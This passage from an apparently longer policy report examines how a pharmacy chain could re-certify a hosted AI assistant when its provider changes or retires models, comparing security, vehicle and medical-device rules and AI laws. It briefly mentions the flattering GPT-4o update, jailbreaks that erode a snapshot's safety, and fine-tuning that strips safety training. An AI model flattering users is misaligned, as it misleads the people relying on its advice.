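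Staff can still save time by running the most important questions first. If a new version gives five harmful answers to the first 100, they can reject it immediately, because a version with a 1% rate would give that many only about 0.3% of the time. If the first 100 answers are all harmless, they still have to run the rest, because 100 harmless answers only support the claim that the rate is below 3%.

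## Rules for re-certifying a changed system

Testing a replacement model leaves open who may decide that it is safe enough and what happens to the old model's approval. Regulators of security products, vehicles and medical devices have had rules on both points for years. Most of these rules assume that the company holding the certificate controls when its product changes, but the pharmacy chain has no control over when its hosted models change.

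### Minor and major changes under Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards and firewalls. An independent laboratory tests one version of a product, and a national authority certifies that version. *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the scheme's development board (CCDB), sets out the rules for later versions.

After a change, the developer tests the product and writes an impact analysis report, which describes each change and lists the evidence it affects. The authority that issued the certificate reads the report and decides whether the change is minor or major. If it is minor, the authority adds the new version to the certificate's listing, usually without further work by the laboratory. If it is major, a laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing any earlier results that still apply, and the authority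 issues a new certificate. *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from Sweden's certification body CSEC, describes the same two routes and follows a 2024 revision of the rules.

Whether a change is minor or major depends on how it affects the assurance, not on how much of the product it touches, so a bug fix can be either. CCDB gives examples but acknowledges that there is no fixed method for telling the two apart.

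Several minor changes can also add up to a major one. Japan's certification body, the IPA, therefore asks developers to check the total change since the originally certified version as well as the latest change. The pharmacy chain needs the same precaution, because several small declines could each pass a comparison with the previous version.

In one of the scheme's examples, a change to software outside the certified boundary is probably minor if the interface stays the same. If the chain drew the boundary around its own app and left out the hosted assistant, Google's switch from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon would look minor because both models accept requests in the same format, even though the advice customers receive could be very different. The boundary therefore has to include the model, but then the chain can't write a proper impact analysis report, because only the provider knows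 what it changed. The chain can only describe the differences it finds by testing.

### Certificates that expire

Common Criteria certificates once lasted indefinitely. Since June 2019, the authorities that recognise one another's certificates have limited them to five years by default. CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021) explains that a certificate is technically valid only at the time of issue, because nobody can predict how attacks will develop. The five-year limit is an administrative compromise between the needs of certification bodies and those of businesses.

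The holder can extend the certificate through a re-assessment, in which a laboratory tries current attacks on the unchanged product. If the product resists them as well as the certificate requires, and the holder publishes the report, the certificate gets another five years. If the product falls short, the holder can publish the lower level of resistance and keep the original expiry date, or keep the report private and lose the certificate. Adding a new version through the minor-change route doesn't restart the certificate's validity period, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*.

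The same reasoning applies to language models. A snapshot whose weights never change can become less safe when somebody invents a better jailbreak, so passing a test against last year's attacks is weak evidence that it will resist this year's. Five years would be far too long for a certificate to last, because Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 14 months after the date in its name. A certificate for the pharmacy's assistant could expire after six months or when the provider retires or changes the model, whichever comes first. An expiry date alone would not help if the provider changed the model on the second day.

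### Vehicle software updates

Cars now receive software updates over the internet, which raises much the same problem as updates to hosted models. In Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, the UN (2021) requires the manufacturer to assess whether each update affects any system that an authority has approved. The manufacturer must consider, for example, whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification".

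The *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (Informal Working Group on Cyber Security and Over the Air issues, 2024) describes the procedure for India's closely related standard. If an update doesn't affect any approval, the manufacturer can install it without contacting the authority, but has to document the change. If the update may affect an approval, the manufacturer has to seek an extension or a new certification before installing it. The authority periodically audits a sample of the records to check that the manufacturer's decisions were right.

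Such audits are more likely to catch repeated mistakes than a single one. If a manufacturer wrongly classifies 10 of 500 updates as harmless and an auditor reads 50 of the 500 records at random, the auditor has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the mistakes. If there is only one mistake, the chance is 10%.

Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer can also give each approved system an identification number that changes only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. An accompanying auditable register lists every software version with data such as hashes, which reveal any change, including those that don't affect the approval. A document listed on GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* page interprets a later amendment as requiring such a number for every approval assessed during updates, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system. A hosted model normally has only one name,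 and the earlier audits found that outsiders can't use it to check for changes, whether or not they would affect an approval.

The UN also requires the manufacturer's update process to have a certificate, which is valid for at most three years. Approvals of existing vehicles remain valid after the certificate expires. After a failed or interrupted over-the-air update, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The pharmacy chain can design a safe state, such as sending every question to a pharmacist, but it can't return to a model that its provider has retired.

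The Indian manual's procedure applies to updates "under the control of the vehicle manufacturer". A car maker that used a hosted model for an approved function would have trouble meeting these rules, because its supplier could change the function without asking.

### Medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress added an alternative for changes that the maker can describe in advance, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI-enabled device software asks for three things:

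- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the results each one has to achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without another submission if it follows the protocol. If a change fails its tests or goes beyond the plan, the exemption doesn't apply. To prevent gradual decline, the law also requires that when the FDA judges whether a later device is equivalent to this one, it compare the later device only with the version it cleared before any changes under the plan.

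This kind of plan would suit a company that retrains its own triage model on new enquiries every quarter. It is less suited to a hosted assistant, because the FDA expects the modifications to be specific and few enough to verify. A plan that says "We will adopt whatever model our provider recommends" leaves the modification unspecified until the provider decides. A plan to switch between two existing, already tested models seems more promising.

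IEC 62304, an international standard for medical device software, addresses components made by someone else, which it calls software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. The term covers generally available software not developed for medical devices, and older software without adequate development records. A hosted language model would fit the first description if a device maker could treat a remote service as part of its software.

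The standard makes the device maker responsible for the component. The maker has to record the component's name, manufacturer and exact version, and plan how to handle upgrades, bug fixes and obsolescence. For software that could contribute to injury, the maker also has to state what the component must do and check the supplier's published lists of known faults. Each change goes through the maker's change control, and regulators or auditors can inspect the records.

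This is practical for a library installed on a device, because the old version stays until the maker replaces it. But a provider that reroutes requests has in effect replaced a component without a change request. The lists of faults may not exist either. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine model providers publish release notes, but only two flag safety-relevant changes, and only three or four (their paper gives both numbers) document behaviour changes for particular versions.

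| Rules | Who decides whether the approval survives | Main evidence | Control over the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | The certifying authority | The developer's impact analysis and tests | Assumed for the certified product |
| UN Regulation 156 | The manufacturer first, then the authority if an approval is affected | An assessment and record of each update | Assumed |
| FDA change plans | The FDA in advance, then the maker within the plan | The approved protocol and its test results | Assumed for planned changes |
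| IEC 62304 | The device maker, subject to inspection | Version records, fault lists and risk analysis | The supplier writes the component, but the maker chooses when to install it |

IEC 62304 is the closest fit for the pharmacy's situation because it applies even when the maker doesn't know how a supplier built the component. A provider could meet the standard's remaining assumption by keeping each snapshot available until the customer has approved a replacement.

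### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a conformity assessment before a company puts a high-risk AI system on the market. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the company carries out this assessment itself. The list includes emergency patient triage, so the pharmacy's triage model might qualify, depending on what the chain uses it for.

A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation are not substantial modifications. This approach resembles the FDA's plans, although for most listed uses no regulator approves the European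 plan beforehand.

The definition doesn't specify who must make the change. If a model provider reroutes the assistant in a high-risk app to a new model, the app may have undergone a substantial modification that its owner did not choose, and the owner would then need a new assessment for a system already in service. The Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's provider needs. The owner could try to include notice of changes in that agreement, but a small customer may have little power to negotiate.

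The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models placed on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems, the 2024 text set 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The consolidated text gives the date that applies to each type of high-risk system.

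The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models treat a model that its developer trains further as the same model, so a new snapshot doesn't automatically count as a new one. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes a provider in their own right only if the modification is large, which as a guide means using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The pharmacy's fine-tune would fall far below this threshold, but fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training.

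### Model reports under the EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers model providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Providers that sign it write a Model Report for each of these models, explaining why they consider its large-scale risks acceptable.

Providers have to update the report if they have reason to believe that something, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident, has materially undermined this explanation. A provider that makes such a change deliberately has to finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. The update includes a changelog with a version number and a date.

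Signatories also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities, tendencies and uses haven't changed. The Code allows a lighter assessment for a model that is *similarly safe or safer* relative to one the provider has already fully assessed. This could apply to a smaller model derived from a larger one, but the provider must show that the comparison holds for each risk.

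These duties cover risks on the scale of a major cyberattack, and the report goes to the EU's AI Office. A new version that more often omits a warning about a drug interaction would probably not require an update to the report. The chain would therefore learn little from the Code about whether its own 1% claim still held.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

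The law largely leaves large developers to decide how much they can modify a model before it needs a new report, and to judge whether they have passed that threshold. Each developer must explain in its published safety framework how it makes this decision, so outsiders can at least read the criteria and object if a company ignores them.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act sets a minimum notice period for retiring a model or requires a provider to return an error instead of rerouting requests. A provider could comply with both laws and still leave the pharmacy chain with a void safety case.

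### Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall argue that terms such as "substantial modification" need clear behavioural thresholds. They point out that the Commission's computing threshold barely covers changes to prompts, filters or routing. They propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty.

A capability trigger requires the provider to repeat the full evaluation when a change moves benchmark scores beyond a set limit, significantly alters refusals on a fixed safety test or introduces a new dangerous ability. A drift trigger requires the provider to update its documentation when answers to a large set of prompts move too far from earlier ones. A component trigger requires the provider to log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to a system prompt, filter, router, tool or similar part.

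The proposal would cover much that the companies' own frameworks leave out. A new version that was easier to jailbreak but no more capable could still meet the capability trigger through the safety test. Under the component trigger, companies would have to disclose a stricter filter around unchanged weights, which few other rules would require. However, disclosure after a change would help the pharmacy chain less than notice beforehand. If the reporting period were 30 days, the assistant could answer about 43,000 questions before the chain heard of the change.

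OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a harder case. Its flattery would not have affected benchmark scores or refusals much, and the weights are not on the list of components. The drift trigger might well have caught it, but would only have required updating the documentation, not investigating whether the model had become less safe. A large enough drift should probably lead to a safety review as well.

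Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative and acknowledge that providers could game them. When a test determines whether a company must do expensive work, the company has a reason to optimise for that test. This can happen without deliberate cheating, because engineers who check the same 1,000 questions before every release will tend to fix failures on those questions and overlook others.

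They suggest changing the questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones. Both would make gaming harder but, as they admit, not impossible. Evaluators also can't tell whether a model has changed by comparing its scores on new questions with old scores on different ones, so they would have to put the new questions to the old version too, which requires access to it.

A provider could also divide one large change into several small ones. If the limit is a five-point change in the refusal rate, four updates of four points each could move the rate by 16 points without a re-evaluation. The remedy, which the Japanese scheme uses, is to compare each version with the last fully evaluated version.

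### Practices that would help customers

Kim's migration data suggest that longer notice, the most obvious request, doesn't help much by itself, since more than half of the migrations were late even with six months' notice. Getting the notice to the right person may matter as much as its length. Anthropic emails customers who are using a deprecated model through its own API. It also lets them export their usage by model, which would show the pharmacy which of its systems are affected. It tells customers of cloud platforms to check their dates themselves instead of relying on an email.

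The case for returning an error rather than rerouting is stronger for applications that depend on a safety assurance. A sensible rule would make errors the default for fixed snapshots but let customers opt in to rerouting, since errors cause outages. Customers who request a moving alias have already opted in.

Most other practices depend on immutable identifiers, because nobody can re-certify a change without knowing what changed. Replicate's content hashes show that a host can provide them. But an identifier for the weights alone doesn't show when a provider adds a filter. Providers could adapt the vehicle regulation's two levels by issuing a hash for every configuration and a separate safety version that changes whenever an evaluation no longer applies. Customers would still have to trust the provider to update the safety version honestly.

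If a replacement comes out late, the time both versions are available matters more than the formal notice period. Anthropic appears to set each model's earliest retirement date one year after its release. If so, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had been out for two days when Anthropic announced it as the replacement for Sonnet 4.5, and customers had 63 days with both models. Customers moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 get 122 days of overlap, although the notice period is nearly the same. A rule could therefore guarantee a minimum overlap between a model and its recommended replacement.

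Cloud hosts have sometimes kept old models available for longer than the developer did. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API, and kept serving one of Cohere's models for 338 days after Cohere withdrew it. A customer who moved to a cloud host would still have to check the host's filters and settings.

The pharmacy can adopt change plans without waiting for a regulator. It can decide now which two models it would consider, what limits they must meet and who may approve the switch. It can then test each candidate when it comes out, instead of waiting until the old model is about to be retired. Such a plan is useful only if it specifies the tests in advance, because a plan that only names a fallback would put an untested model into service faster.

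Auditors need access to retired models to investigate past harm. If a customer came to harm in October after following an assistant's advice and the provider retired the assistant in November, an investigator would want to know how often the old model gave the same advice. The vehicle regulation requires manufacturers to keep approval documents for at least ten years after production ends, but documents alone can't show how a retired model would respond to new questions. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which helps only those who can afford it. A shared service for auditors would need far less capacity than a public one, because a full comparison takes 1,830 questions per version and the pharmacy's customers ask more than five times that many in a week. The provider would have to preserve the old system prompt, filters and settings as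 well as the weights.

### A re-test in 60 days

The table gives a plausible timetable for replacing the pharmacy's assistant. The durations are invented, but the steps follow the full re-test described earlier.

| Step | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Read the notice and work out which evidence it affects | 5 | 5 |
| Choose candidates and check privacy and contract terms | 10 | 15 |
| Write fresh questions and recheck the grader and filter | 7 | 22 |
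| Run both versions and have pharmacists review the answers | 7 | 29 |
| Adjust the prompt and test again on fresh questions | 10 | 39 |
| Run the new version on copies of real traffic | 7 | 46 |
| Update and approve the safety case | 4 | 50 |
| Release to 5% of customers | 7 | 57 |

Anthropic's minimum notice period of 60 days leaves three days to spare. If the first candidate fails the comparison on day 29 and staff need another week to test a second, the total rises to 64 days. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose notice period includes the year-end holidays, losing ten days of work would make the process finish a week late. These totals also assume that somebody reads the notice promptly, but the median migration in Kim's study came 39 days after the shutdown.

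Shorter notice would force staff to skip steps in the chain. With the 29 days' notice that Google gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro, they would finish the first comparison on the day the rerouting began. With the 14 days for Gemini 4 Argon, they would still be checking contracts at that point. OpenAI's six months would allow three further attempts, each starting again from the comparison.

Re-certifying a regulated device could take much longer. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary clearance application within 90 days, not counting the time applicants take to answer questions. A maker that needed clearance could not get it within a 60-day notice period unless it had started earlier or already had a suitable change plan.

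### The case against freezing models

Providers have good reasons not to keep every version running, one of which is that old versions take up capacity. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 18 available models and 20 that it had retired since November 2024. If it had retired none, it would have been serving about twice as many models, each needing computers and staff. The retired models would probably get little traffic, so the cost would not double, but some capacity would sit idle in case somebody used them.

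An old version may also have known flaws. Suppose testers find a fault that makes an extra 0.5% of the pharmacy assistant's answers harmful. At 10,000 questions a week, a rule that delayed the repair for 60 days would expose customers to about 430 more harmful answers. Most customers would rather have the repair, even though it would invalidate some of the chain's evidence.

A strict 60-day notice rule might have prevented the flawed GPT-4o update, or at least given people time to test it. But if the rule had also applied to the withdrawal, which OpenAI began within days, the flattering version would have stayed in service until late June.

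Re-certification rules need a separate procedure for emergencies. The provider could make an urgent repair immediately, tell customers the same day which part of the system it had changed, and supply test results soon afterwards. Customers would treat the affected evidence as void until they had checked it. To discourage providers from calling ordinary updates urgent, an auditor could later review a sample of these decisions, as vehicle authorities do.

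A detailed notice about a repaired filter could also help attackers work out what it used to miss, particularly if other services still have the same weakness. The provider could name the component and the kinds of questions affected without describing the flaw, and give auditors the details in confidence.

A provider could partly compromise by keeping the weights fixed while updating the filters, which Anthropic's commitment about its model names permits. The pharmacy chain's tests of the model itself would stay relevant, and the provider could still block a new jailbreak. But the chain would need to know about the new filter immediately, because it might also block legitimate questions.
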